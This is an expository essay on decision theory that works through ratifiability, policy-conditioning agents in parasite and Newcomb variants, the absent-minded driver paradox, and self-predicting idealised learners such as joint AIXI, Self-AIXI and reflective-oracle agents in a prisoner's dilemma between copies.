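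Remaining undecided doesn't help in every sequence of choices. In a problem of Gallow's that Schwarz discusses, the agent takes box A, B or C and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. A reliable predictor has put $0 in the box she will end up with, $100 in the one after it, and −$100 in the one before it. Suppose she has taken A. If she is going to swap, A holds −$100 and B holds $0, so swapping leaves her with −$60 instead of −$100. If she is going to keep A, it holds $0 and B holds $100, so swapping would give her $40 instead of $0. Swapping is causally better by $40 in both cases, and it is ratifiable. Yet agents who swap lose $60, while agents who follow EDT lose nothing. Schwarz compares this to Newcomb's problem, because the predictor in effect puts −$100 in the first box of anyone who follows CDT.

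*Frustration and Delay* describes a case in which an agent who follows CDT ends up worse off without buying anything. A brain scan has already revealed which of two boxes she will eventually take, and $1,000,000 has been put in the other. She can take a box now, or accept a free $1,000 and choose between the boxes in five minutes. One of the boxes seems to her now to be worth at least $500,000, but she expects whichever box she takes later to be empty. Under CDT, she should therefore take a box now and turn down the $1,000, which leaves her $1,000 poorer than if she had waited.

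### Degrees of ratifiability

Some recent theories accept that every option may be unratifiable and ask which comes closest. Gallow in 2020 and David Barnett in 2022 proposed measures that, for two options a and b, give a the score

E[X_a | A = a] − E[X_b | A = a]

and favour the option with the higher score. Going to Aleppo scores −1 − 10 = −11 and staying in Damascus scores 0 − 9 = −9, so the man should stay. With the numbers used above, pressing the button scores −80 and refraining scores −5. In Newcomb's problem two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing −1,000. The rule thus agrees with Egan about the button and with CDT about the boxes.

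According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that it sometimes forbids an option that the agent will take and that, given the information taking it provides, has better prospects than all the others. Two papers from 2024 suggest that any such remedy has drawbacks. Gallow argues that removing instability requires giving up the sure-thing principle, a form of dominance reasoning. Rhys Borchert and Spencer argue that solutions to unstable problems are hard to reconcile with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

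## Valuing a whole policy: the parasite test and the absent-minded driver

Some causal agents in unstable problems lose money over a series of choices. An agent facing such a series could instead value a whole policy, a rule that gives an act for every situation it may meet. If the agent also treats its acts as evidence, it has to decide how much of the policy to count as evidence, because a policy covers situations that may never arise. For example, an agent may know how it would treat a kitten, but it is unclear whether this should affect its beliefs before it meets one.

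Everitt and colleagues study this question by extending their graph for a single decision to a sequence of decisions. At each step the agent chooses an act a, then receives an observation e with utility u(e). It cares about the total utility up to a fixed final step. A hidden state s can influence both its acts and its observations, and every act and observation can influence all later ones.

The agent's beliefs are a probability distribution μ over hidden states and histories. Writing h for the history before each step, μ is the product of μ(s) and two factors for every step:

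μ(a | s, h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

The first factor is the agent's probability for its own act. Everitt and colleagues require it to be positive for every act, whatever the hidden state and the history so far. This avoids the division by zero in the five-and-ten problem, but it makes the model slightly wrong about the agent, whose real policy is deterministic. They accept the mismatch because they want to study problems that arise in planning rather than from a poor model.

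### Three value functions

Let a be the act that policy π selects after history h. Each of the three theories gives it a value of the form

V(h, a) = Σ_e w(e) · [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

where V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π after observing e, and is zero after the final step. The theories differ in the weight w(e):

- Condition on the next act: w(e) = μ(e | h, a)
- Condition on the whole future policy: w(e) = μ(e | h, π)
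- Intervene on the next act: w(e) = μ(e | h, do(a))

In the second formula, conditioning on π means conditioning on the event that all the agent's acts from now until the final step agree with π. All three agents treat their past acts as evidence about the hidden state. The causal agent counts no other acts as evidence and uses μ(s | h). The act-conditioning agent also counts the act it is about to perform, and the policy-conditioning agent counts that act and all later ones.

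Everitt and colleagues also require the policy to be time consistent, meaning that after every history it selects the best act by the agent's own value function. Without this requirement, an agent that dislikes rain could abuse policy conditioning by planning to do something very improbable whenever it rains, which would make rain improbable given the plan. But if it did rain, that act would usually not be the best one, so the plan would fail the requirement.

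### The parasite test

In the main example, the agent has a probability of 0.5 of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. A doctor can remove the risk of illness for a fee of 4. An agent that skips the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if it is infected and 1 if it is healthy. In the agent's model, an agent that meets the kitten pets it with probability 0.8 if infected and 0.2 if healthy. Untreated infection lowers the payoff by 10, and petting a kitten raises it by 1. The model gives seeing the doctor a probability of 0.5 whether or not the agent is infected, so seeing the doctor is not evidence of infection.

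We start with the last choice, whether to pet a kitten. Meeting a kitten lowers the probability of infection from 1/2 to 1/6. Leaving it alone lowers the probability further, to 1/21, while petting it raises the probability to 4/9. Both evidential agents therefore value leaving the kitten alone at −10/21, or about −0.5, and petting it at 1 − 40/9, or about −3.4. If they skip the doctor, they will leave any kitten alone.

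The act-conditioning agent doesn't yet count this as evidence when it decides about the doctor. If it skips the doctor, it has a 0.4 probability of meeting no kitten, which would prove that it is infected. Skipping is then worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

Seeing the doctor is worth −4, so it goes.

The policy-conditioning agent also conditions on how it would treat a kitten. Its model contains three courses of events in which it skips the doctor and its later act matches the policy.

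| Course of events | Probability |
|---|---|
| Infected, meets a kitten, leaves it alone | 0.01 |
| Infected, meets no kitten | 0.10 |
| Healthy, meets a kitten, leaves it alone | 0.20 |

The total is 0.31, so the probability of meeting no kitten is now 10/31, or about 0.32. Skipping the doctor is worth

(10/31) × (−10) + (21/31) × (−10/21) ≈ −3.5

This is better than −4, so the agent stays at home, reassured by its plan to leave kittens alone.

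This result depends on how the model treats the second step when there is no kitten. The agent must still act, and the model gives each of two idle acts a probability of 0.5. Only one of them agrees with the policy, so the middle row is 0.10 instead of 0.20. Without this factor of 0.5, the probability of meeting no kitten becomes 20/41, skipping the doctor is worth about −5.1, and the policy-conditioning agent sees the doctor after all. An infected agent that meets no kitten has trivially kept to a policy of not petting kittens, so keeping to it is weak evidence of health.

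In the informal story, the agent learns that it is disposed to leave a kitten alone, even if it never meets one. Suppose 20 percent of infected agents and 80 percent of healthy ones have this disposition, independently of whether they meet a kitten. Learning that it has the disposition lowers the agent's probability of infection to 0.2, and skipping the doctor is then worth −2. Everitt and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds without the idle act, but only if the model includes a variable for what the agent would do in situations it never reaches.

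The causal agent's probability of infection stays at 1/6 when it decides whether to pet the kitten, so it would pet the kitten, for a value of 1 − 10/6 ≈ −0.67. Skipping the doctor is worth 0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−0.67) = −4.4, so it sees the doctor too. It assigns skipping a lower value than either evidential agent does, even though it expects to enjoy petting the kitten. If everyone skipped the doctor and left kittens alone, half of the people would be infected and the average payoff would be −5.

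### A contract and a look inside

Everitt and colleagues also give two sequential versions of Newcomb's problem. In both, the predictor errs 1 percent of the time and the agent starts with a 0.5 probability that the opaque box is full.

In the first version, before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that makes it pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. The predictor knows about the contract and fills the box for anyone who signs.

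| Policy | Value for both evidential agents | Value for the causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Sign, take one box | 700,000 | 700,000 |
| Sign, take both boxes | 699,000 | 699,000 |
| Refuse, take one box | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Refuse, take both boxes | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The evidential agents don't need the contract because they will take one box anyway. The causal agent signs because it would otherwise take both boxes, and the contract causes the predictor to fill the opaque one. The figure of 501,000 assumes that the causal agent's prior probability of the box being full without a contract is 0.5. Signing has the higher causal value whenever that probability is below 0.699. An agent that expects to take both boxes should think the probability is very low, which makes the contract more attractive. The causal agent would refuse the contract if it were offered after the prediction.

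In the second version, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once any of the three agents has looked, its act is no longer evidence about the contents, and it takes both boxes. The evidential agents therefore avoid looking. The act-conditioning agent assigns a value of 990,000 to not looking and taking one box, and 501,000 to looking and taking both. The causal agent is indifferent between looking and not looking, because it takes both boxes either way.

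The policy-conditioning agent also values a third policy, looking and then taking one box whatever it sees, at 990,000. But this policy is not time consistent, because after seeing the million, the agent would value taking both boxes at 1,001,000 and taking one at 1,000,000. Conditioning on a policy therefore doesn't make an agent updateless, since the agent still revises its values after each observation. An updateless evidential agent could look and still take one box.

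The following table gives the choices in all five of their problems.

| Problem | Conditions on the next act | Conditions on the policy | Intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb | One box | One box | Both boxes |
| Newcomb with a contract | Refuse, one box | Refuse, one box | Sign, one box |
| Newcomb with a look inside | Don't look, one box | Don't look, one box | Indifferent about looking, both boxes |
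| Parasite, no doctor available | Don't pet | Don't pet | Pet |
| Parasite, doctor available | Doctor, don't pet | No doctor, don't pet | Doctor, pet |

Everitt and colleagues judge a theory by whether its followers win. They count one-boxing as winning because one-boxers end up richer, and petting the kitten as winning because it yields more utility, so they conclude that neither EDT nor CDT is the final answer. I think they use two different standards. When no doctor is available and everyone meets a kitten, agents that pet it average −7 and agents that leave it alone average −2, so the agents that do better are the ones making what the paper counts as the losing choice. Petting wins only if we hold the rate of infection fixed, which gives −4 for petting and −5 for not petting. If we hold the contents of the box fixed in the same way, taking both boxes wins.

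### Why there is only one causal version

There are two evidential theories but only one causal theory, because in this model intervening on the whole future policy gives the same result as intervening on the next act. If the agent intervenes on all its future acts, their factors drop out, and the probability of the next observation e is a sum over hidden states and over all later observations. The later observations' probabilities add up to 1 whatever the later acts are, which leaves

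μ(e | h, do(π)) = Σ_s μ(s | h) · μ(e | s, h, a)

The right-hand side includes no act after a. Later acts still affect the agent's total utility, but the agent learns nothing about e by supposing them.

The proof depends on a graph in which nothing responds to the policy. In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett defends a causal theory for agents whose policies do affect predictions. The theory keeps CDT's view that only causal dependence matters, but it evaluates policies because predictors and simulations respond to how an agent would act in a given situation. As in the updateless version of CDT, intervening on the policy can then change a prediction that intervening on the act would not change. Barnett's agent also refuses to condition on some of its observations. Barnett argues that this helps an agent that needs to give others reliable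 assurances.

The causal agent's choices also depend on what the modeller puts into the hidden state. From any model μ, we can build a second model that has only one hidden state but gives the same probability to every act after each history and to every observation after each history and act. The two evidential agents behave identically in both models, since their value functions use only these probabilities. The causal agent may behave differently in the two models. In the second, an act cannot be evidence about the hidden state because only one is possible, so the causal agent chooses whatever the act-conditioning agent chooses.

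In the parasite problem without a doctor, for example, the parasite accounts for the link between petting and illness in the original model. The second model includes only the probability of illness, which is 0.8 after petting and 0.2 after not petting. The graph has an arrow from act to observation, so the causal agent treats this difference as an effect of petting and leaves the kitten alone. Everitt and colleagues say that how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance events in the environment is an open question. Until someone answers it, the quality of causal advice in this framework depends on the modeller's causal judgement.

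### The absent-minded driver

All these agents remember what they have done. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, consider a driver who does not. He is in a bar, planning his drive home along a highway with two junctions. Turning off at the first takes him to a dangerous area, worth 0, and turning off at the second takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night in a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same to him, and at either one he can't remember whether he has already passed the other.

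If he must decide in the bar either to turn off or to continue, he should continue, for a payoff of 1. He can do better by choosing at random at each junction. If he continues with probability p each time, his expected payoff is

4 · p(1 − p) + 1 · p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, so the best value of p is 2/3, which is worth 4/3.

Randomising helps here only because the driver may apply the same rule twice on one journey. If an agent can never face the same situation twice without knowing it, some deterministic policy is at least as good as any random one. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof of this, which they credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell. Under that condition, the expected payoff is linear in each probability the agent chooses, so 0 or 1 is among the best values. The driver's payoff isn't linear, because it contains p². Tossing a coin once in the bar and following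 it at both junctions wouldn't help, because his expected payoff would be an average of 0, for always turning off, and 1, for always driving on. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) considers a driver who cares only about turning off at the second junction. His probability of success is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2. This random policy is uniquely best only because he must choose among policies without memory.

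### Reasoning at the junction

The driver now reaches a junction. If he had planned to continue every time, he would think he was equally likely to be at the first or the second. Turning off would then have an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2, compared with 1 for keeping to the plan. He would therefore want to turn off, even though he has learnt nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed. But if he concludes that he always turns off, he must be at the first junction, and should continue.

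The same conflict arises with the random plan. Let α be his probability of being at the first junction, and suppose he now reconsiders the probability p of continuing for the rest of the journey. His expected payoff is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p)

The formula needs a value for α, which depends on the driver's own policy. Over many journeys with a fixed p, he would reach the second junction p times as often as the first, so α = 1/(1 + p). His plan of continuing with probability 2/3 gives α = 0.6. But with α fixed at 0.6, the formula is highest at p = 1/3, where it gives 1.8, compared with 1.6 at p = 2/3. If he switched to 1/3, α would rise to 0.75, and the best p would become 1/2. Only p = 4/9 is best given the α it implies. From the bar, that policy is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19, less than the 1.25 he would get by tossing a fair coin at each junction.

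Piccione and Rubinstein also consider calculating α by dividing the probability of each complete journey equally among the junctions on it. At p = 2/3 this gives α = 2/3, and the best p is then 5/12, so the conflict remains. Philosophers face the same choice between methods in the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin toss determines whether someone wakes once or twice, with no memory of any earlier waking. "Thirders" count wakings, as the first method counts junctions, while "halfers" keep the coin's probability at one half.

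The second method can also cost money. Suppose a fair coin flip determines whether a traveller passes one stop or two, and he cannot tell the stops apart. At each stop he can take a bet that wins $1.10 if he is on the one-stop route and loses $1 otherwise. The second method gives each route a probability of 1/2, so he accepts every time. He wins $1.10 on half of his journeys and loses $2 on the other half. The first method gives the one-stop route a probability of 1/3, so he declines.

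One might hope to repair the calculation by putting 1/(1 + p) in place of α before choosing p. A commenter on a forum post, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, does this and gets

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

which is highest at about p = 0.53. As the commenter explains, this is the right average for settling bets that someone offers at every junction, but the driver shouldn't maximise it, because it counts the journeys that pass both junctions twice. The only journey with a single junction ends in the dangerous area and pays nothing. The top line is therefore exactly twice the payoff calculated in the bar, and the bottom line is the average number of junctions he reaches. At p = 2/3 the formula gives 1.6, although he valued the same journey at 4/3 in the bar.

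### Who controls the other junction

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. They hold that a driver at one junction can decide only what he does there. He should take his behaviour at the other junction as given, while knowing that the same reasoning applies at both. Suppose he continues with probability q at the other junction, so that α = 1/(1 + q). Then

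Value of turning off now = 4q / (1 + q)

Value of continuing now = (4 − 2q) / (1 + q)

These are equal when q = 2/3. If he is more likely than that to continue at the other junction, he should turn off at this one, and if less likely, he should continue. At 2/3 both acts are worth 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his plan.

The agreement with the plan arises because the value of continuing minus the value of turning off is (4 − 6q)/(1 + q), and the numerator is the slope of the payoff curve from the bar. A small change in the shared probability has one effect through each junction, and the belief α weights the two effects in the same proportion as the planning calculation does. Piccione and Rubinstein had already reached this result under the name "modified multiself consistency", and proved that an optimal plan always passes this test. But a plan that passes need not be optimal. If two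 choices must match to produce a good outcome, a poor matching pair can pass because changing only one of them makes things worse. Aumann and colleagues reply that the driver can coordinate his choices only in the bar. Board, in *The Not-So-Absent-Minded Driver*, finds that the best plan can fail a test of this kind if the situations the agent cannot tell apart do not form separate groups.

In most of the answers to the basic problem that Piccione and Rubinstein collect in their reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), the driver still turns off with probability 1/3. Joseph Halpern reaches this result by assuming that a driver who reconsiders his plan must be at the first junction. Itzhak Gilboa's *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that we should never formulate a problem so that an agent can face the same decision point twice on one path. Gilboa replaces the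 driver with two agents, either of whom may be called first, and in their only symmetric equilibrium both follow the driver's best plan. Piccione and Rubinstein object that these two agents also have an equilibrium in which one always turns off and the other always continues. Its expected payoff is 2, which is more than the driver can achieve.

They say they have no firm view on how to resolve the paradox, although they think committing to the best plan is obviously the right rule of behaviour. They also deny that Aumann and colleagues' assumption is the only reasonable one. Under that assumption, a driver considering a different act must treat it as a single exception, with no bearing on what he does in identical circumstances later. An evidential decision theorist would make the same complaint. The forum's wiki entry, *absent minded driver dilemma*, points out that nobody is predicting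 the driver, so any difficulty is of his own making. His acts at the two junctions are correlated because he uses the same rule at both, much as the twins in the prisoner's dilemma do. *Lost memories and useless coins* says that combining halfing or thirding with evidential or causal decision theory gives four different solutions.

Piccione and Rubinstein also describe a case in which a choice at one junction does control the other. The driver uses a computer program that calculates his best plan. At each junction he can follow its advice or replace it, for the rest of the journey, with one that continues with a fixed probability. Suppose that probability is 1/3 and he believes he kept the original program at any earlier junction. Replacing it is then worth 1.8, and keeping it 1.6. But a driver who always replaces it averages 1, while one who always keeps it averages 4/3. I think this shows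 that Aumann and colleagues' answer depends on what the driver can physically control, because even causal reasoning can lead him away from the best plan when he can bind his later self.

### Putting the coin into the state

Piccione and Rubinstein suggest that the driver should perhaps stop maximising expected payoff using beliefs that depend on his own acts. Whether he is at the second junction depends on what he did at the first, so a table with columns "first junction" and "second junction" has the same defect as the first table for the threatened car.

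When the driver plans at the bar, the only uncertainty is what he introduces himself by randomizing. The decision table therefore has one column, with a payoff of 0 for always turning off and 1 for always continuing. A policy of continuing with probability 2/3 doesn't fit into this table, because an act in Savage's sense assigns one definite consequence to each state, and this policy could lead to 0, 4 or 1 in the same state. We could let consequences be lotteries, but Savage's own formulation doesn't include them.

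Alternatively, we can treat the randomising device as part of the state. Suppose the driver carries a device that shows red with probability 1/3 and green with probability 2/3, independently each time he looks. A state now specifies what the device would show at each junction, including any he never reaches.

| Policy | Red, red (1/9) | Red, green (2/9) | Green, red (2/9) | Green, green (4/9) | Expected payoff |
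|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always turn off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always continue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Turn off on red | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4/3 |
| Turn off on green | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each policy is now an ordinary act in Savage's sense, with a fixed payoff in every state, and the probabilities of the states don't depend on which policy he chooses. The forum post uses the same construction, writing the journey as a short program with a separate random input for each junction, then choosing the rule with the highest average payoff over all inputs. The calculation never uses the probability of being at the first junction. The post describes this as a drawback, because such a probability seems to make sense.

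The table also depends on the two readings being independent. If the device always showed the same colour at both junctions, turning off on red could never yield 4, and the best policy would be to continue. If it always showed different colours, with either colour equally likely to come first, turning off on red would yield 0 or 4 and average 2, the same as for Gilboa's two agents in their unequal roles. If it always showed green first and red second, turning off on red would get the driver home every time, because the colour would show him which junction he had reached.

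## Ideal learners that predict their own acts

Everitt and colleagues gave their agents a fixed model of the world, so the agents' choices depended on how the modeller had built it. AIXI, an idealised agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, instead learns its model from experience. It considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, a class that includes all computable environments. Each environment starts with a weight of 2^−K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest description, so simpler environments get more weight. No computer could run AIXI, but it describes precisely what an unlimited learner would do.

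In this theory, an environment takes the agent's acts as inputs and gives probabilities for what the agent observes, including rewards. AIXI updates its weights on possible environments by Bayes's rule after each observation, then takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected total reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a video game player who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

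AIXI fits Savage's form, with its plans as the acts and its environments as the states. Because the environments can involve chance, they can also be treated as Lewis's dependency hypotheses. AIXI assigns a probability to every environment but none to its own acts. In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) applies to AIXI Levi's slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction.

### One model for acts and observations

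Wyeth and Hutter study what happens if the agent predicts its acts as well. Their "joint AIXI" treats acts and observations as a single sequence, so each hypothesis ν_i also gives probabilities for what the agent will do. Let h be the history so far and w_i(h) the weight of hypothesis i after that history. The probability of observation e after act a is

P(e | h, a) = Σ_i w_i(h, a) · ν_i(e | h, a)

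with the weights

w_i(h, a) = w_i(h) · ν_i(a | h) / Σ_j w_j(h) · ν_j(a | h)

The formula for the weights is Bayes's rule with the act as the evidence. An act raises the weight of a hypothesis that gave the act a higher probability than the others did on average. AIXI's formula has no factor ν_i(a | h), so its acts leave the weights unchanged.

In the smoking lesion problem, suppose two equally weighted hypotheses remain, one in which the agent has the lesion and one in which it doesn't. The probabilities of smoking and cancer are the same as before. When joint AIXI considers smoking, the weight of the lesion hypothesis rises to 0.8, so it expects a 0.42 risk of cancer, as EDT does. AIXI keeps the weights equal and expects a risk of 0.3, as CDT does. Wyeth and Hutter therefore describe joint AIXI as following a kind of EDT that conditions only on the next act.

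Wyeth and Hutter also describe a version in between. It turns each joint hypothesis into an environment by keeping only its predictions of observations, then updates the weights on observations but not on acts. With the two lesion hypotheses, this gives AIXI's answer of 0.3. But the class of joint hypotheses is so large that it contains mixtures of other hypotheses, and within such a mixture an act can still be evidence. They suggest that this version gives some weight to both EDT and CDT, while updating the weights as CDT would. Everitt and colleagues had encountered the same ambiguity when they asked how to divide uncertainty between the hidden state and chance.

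### A world that copies the act

Unlike AIXI, Joint AIXI has to predict a sequence that includes its own acts, but its policy is too hard to compute for any of its hypotheses to describe. The usual guarantees for Bayesian learners assume that one of the learner's hypotheses generated the data, so Wyeth and Hutter consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the acts.

The test is an environment that repeats the agent's act, so act 1 produces observation 1 and act 0 produces observation 0. AIXI learns this quickly because the probability it assigns to the whole run of correct observations can never fall below its initial weight on this environment. If that weight were 0.01, AIXI could assign the correct observation a probability below one half at most six times, because seven such errors would bring the probability of the whole run below 0.008.

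Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Using a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, Wyeth and Hutter prove that the corresponding product falls to zero for some sequence of acts, which no program could generate. However many copies joint AIXI has observed, at some later steps it assigns the next copy a probability that is below 1 by at least some fixed amount.

The proof concerns the standard version of the theory, in which the probabilities of the next symbol can sum to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. The missing amount is the probability that the sequence ends. Dividing the probabilities by their sum at every step normalises them. Wyeth and Hutter show that, with this change, joint AIXI learns any deterministic environment in its class. Its probability for the correct next observation approaches 1 whatever acts the adversary chooses, provided the interaction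 never ends.

Together, the two results imply that the unnormalised agent also stops expecting the wrong observation in the copying world, because normalising changes the total probability but not the ratio between the right observation and the wrong one. The agent's lasting error is to think that the sequence might end, which seems less serious than being unable to learn that the world copies its acts.

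Wyeth and Hutter think the positive result probably doesn't extend to environments that involve chance, but the question is open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would ever fail on its own, since it chooses acts to get rewards and may never produce a sequence like the adversary's. The positive result covers only the acts the agent takes, so it guarantees nothing about what other acts would have led to. Neither result favours EDT or CDT, because in the copying world the act causes the observation and both theories call for the same prediction.

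### A grain of truth

Joint AIXI would be easier to justify if its hypotheses included the true world, with the agent in it. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a similar condition in 1993, for players who learn about each other in a repeated game. A player's beliefs contain a "grain of truth" if they give positive probability to the way the others really play. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 implies that her forecasts then converge to the truth. The theorem doesn't require the other players to keep behaving the same way, so they can be learning too.

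The condition is hard to meet when the players reason about each other. Suppose Anna and Bob each have a list of strategies that the other might use, and Anna's best strategy given her list is not on Bob's. If we add it, Bob's beliefs change, and his new best strategy may not be on Anna's list. Adding that one changes her best strategy again. Several later papers proved that the condition is impossible to meet under various assumptions. It is easy to meet if each list contains only one strategy and the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, in which each is a best reply to the others. But *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that players with such lists have nothing to learn. AIXI fails the condition whenever it meets another AIXI, because neither agent considers an environment that contains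 the other's policy.

An agent that predicts itself has this problem even when it is alone. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, explain that the true world then includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior. If we change the prior to include the true world, we also change the policy, and therefore the true world.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a solution in 2015, the reflective oracle. In computer science, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary program can answer. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that program T outputs 1 greater than q?", where T may consult the same oracle. Its answer is correct whenever the probability is above or below q. If the probability is exactly q, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

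The man in Damascus shows why this helps. Under CDT, he should go to Aleppo if his probability of going is below 0.45 and stay if it is above. Suppose he is a program that asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 0.45, then stays if the answer is yes and goes if it is no. If the answer were always yes, he would never go, so the correct answer would be no. If it were always no, he would always go, so the correct answer would be yes. The only consistent probability of going is exactly 0.45. At that probability the oracle may randomise, and it answers no 45 percent of the time. Demski and Garrabrant describe reflective oracles as randomising wherever a definite answer would lead to paradox.

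We can now replace AIXI's hypotheses with programs with access to a reflective oracle. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), the best policy for a Bayesian agent with these hypotheses is itself a program of this kind. So the hypotheses include worlds with other equally powerful Bayesian agents, and each agent's beliefs contain a grain of truth about the others.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein published this approach in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues say that paper didn't fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they provide a solution. Their Bayesian players approach a Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. If the players don't know the game, they still approach one if they use Thompson sampling. A player using this method picks a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true.

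No program can compute a reflective oracle exactly. A program can approximate one ever more closely, but it cannot compute how close it has come. Wyeth and Hutter count this approximability as an advantage over AIXI, since nobody has proved that AIXI can be approximated in the same way. The agents still need unlimited computing power, which Wyeth and Hutter consider the main weakness of the approach.

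### Self-prediction without evidence

An agent can predict its own acts without treating them as evidence about the world. Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It has one mixture of hypotheses about its environment and a separate one about its own policy. It predicts what would follow from each available act, including its own later acts, and picks the act with the highest predicted reward.

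Self-AIXI thus improves on its predicted behaviour by one step. As it observes itself doing this, it comes to expect such improvements in its later choices too. Improving by one step on behaviour that already includes one-step improvements amounts to planning two steps ahead, and repeating this extends the planning further. Catt and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI, which plans its whole future.

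Self-AIXI's acts change only its beliefs about its policy, and its observations change only its beliefs about the environment. In the smoking problem, it could assign smoking a probability of 0.5 and still expect a 0.3 risk of cancer whichever act it considered. So assigning probabilities to one's own acts, which Spohn and Levi opposed, leads to evidential reasoning only if the agent's beliefs about itself are also linked to its beliefs about the world.

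Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's true policy is among those it considers, but they gave no example in which this holds. Wyeth and colleagues used reflective oracles to construct an example, and Meulemans and colleagues did so independently.

### Coupled beliefs

Meulemans and colleagues restore the link with "embedded Bayesian agents", whose hypotheses describe whole universes, each consisting of a policy for the agent and an environment for it to act in. Like joint AIXI, the agents use both their acts and their observations to update the weights of these hypotheses. The prior must give every possible history a positive probability, which the paper calls a "grain of uncertainty", so that every act has a well-defined conditional expectation. The agents value a possible next act by conditioning on it. Meulemans and colleagues chose this form of EDT because it allows new kinds of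 cooperation and resembles how current AI models make predictions.

For a policy π and an environment ν, they measure the link by

S = log [ w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν)) ]

where w is the agent's prior. They call this the degree of functional similarity. Suppose two players each have a probability of 0.5 of being a cooperator, and a probability of 0.2 of being copies of each other. The probability that both are cooperators is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3. If the players were independent, it would be 0.25, so S is log 1.2. If S is zero for every pair of policy and environment, an embedded agent behaves exactly like one with separate beliefs about itself and the world.

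Meulemans and colleagues argue that a rational prior should contain such links, because AI systems may come from the same base model, animals share genes, and unrelated agents can arrive at the same solution to a problem. A prior that favours simple universes also gives extra weight to copies, since describing two identical agents takes roughly half as many bits as describing two different agents of similar complexity.

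They also prove that, averaged over universes, an agent with linked beliefs predicts at least as well as one that has the same beliefs about each part but treats the parts as independent. This result is limited because the average uses the linked prior itself. In a universe where agents are less alike than the prior suggests, the linked beliefs may do worse.

### The prisoner's dilemma between copies

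Meulemans and colleagues apply this to a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs for the agent.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

As in the earlier twin dilemma, CDT recommends defecting, while EDT recommends cooperating if the agent is certain that the other player is an exact copy.

Now suppose the agent isn't certain. Let c be its probability that the other player is a copy, and p the probability that the other player cooperates if it isn't. The evidential values are

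Cooperating: 2c + 2(1 − c)p

Defecting: c + (1 − c)(1 + 2p)

The expected value of cooperating exceeds that of defecting by 2c − 1, so the agent should cooperate if c is above one half. The value of p doesn't matter, because defecting against an unrelated player gains 1 whatever that player does.

In the paper's example, two such agents play round after round, but each cares only about the current round, so neither has a reason to build a reputation or punish the other. Both start with a probability α that they are copies. Otherwise, they think, each one's policy is an independent draw from the same prior. Let m_k be the probability that a policy drawn from this prior defects in the first k rounds against a player who also defects. After k rounds of mutual defection, Bayes's rule gives

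c = α / (α + (1 − α) · m_k)

Copies always make the same choice and unrelated players match only by chance, so c rises with every matching round. c exceeds one half once α > m_k / (1 + m_k).

For example, let α be 0.2, and suppose the prior assigns probability 0.1 to policies that always defect against a defector and 0.9/2^n to policies that first cooperate with one in round n, for n = 1, 2, 3, ….

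| Rounds of mutual defection | m_k | Probability of a copy | Evidential advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.31 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.325 | 0.43 | −0.13 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 0.54 | +0.08 |

The agents defect three times and cooperate from the fourth round on. Their growing belief that they are copies is correct, since they have the same prior and break ties in the same way, and therefore run the same policy. After they first cooperate, c jumps to about 0.82.

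If α had been 1/11 or less, c would never have exceeded one half. The agents would then have defected forever and received 1 per round instead of 2, even though they were copies and kept gaining evidence of it. Whether these agents ever cooperate therefore depends on the prior, and the case for a high α depends on the argument from simplicity.

An agent with separate beliefs can reach the same result if it doesn't know the causal structure of the game. Meulemans and colleagues have such an agent assign probability α to its environment copying its acts. Its weights change in the same way, so it starts to cooperate in the same round, but it believes that its cooperation causes the other player's. An observer therefore couldn't infer from the cooperation that the agent reasons evidentially. Meulemans and colleagues reply that a high α is harder to justify for the copying environment, which they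 call ad hoc, than for identical agents. This reply seems weak on grounds of simplicity, since Wyeth and Hutter use a world that repeats the agent's acts as their simplest possible environment.

### Embedded equilibria

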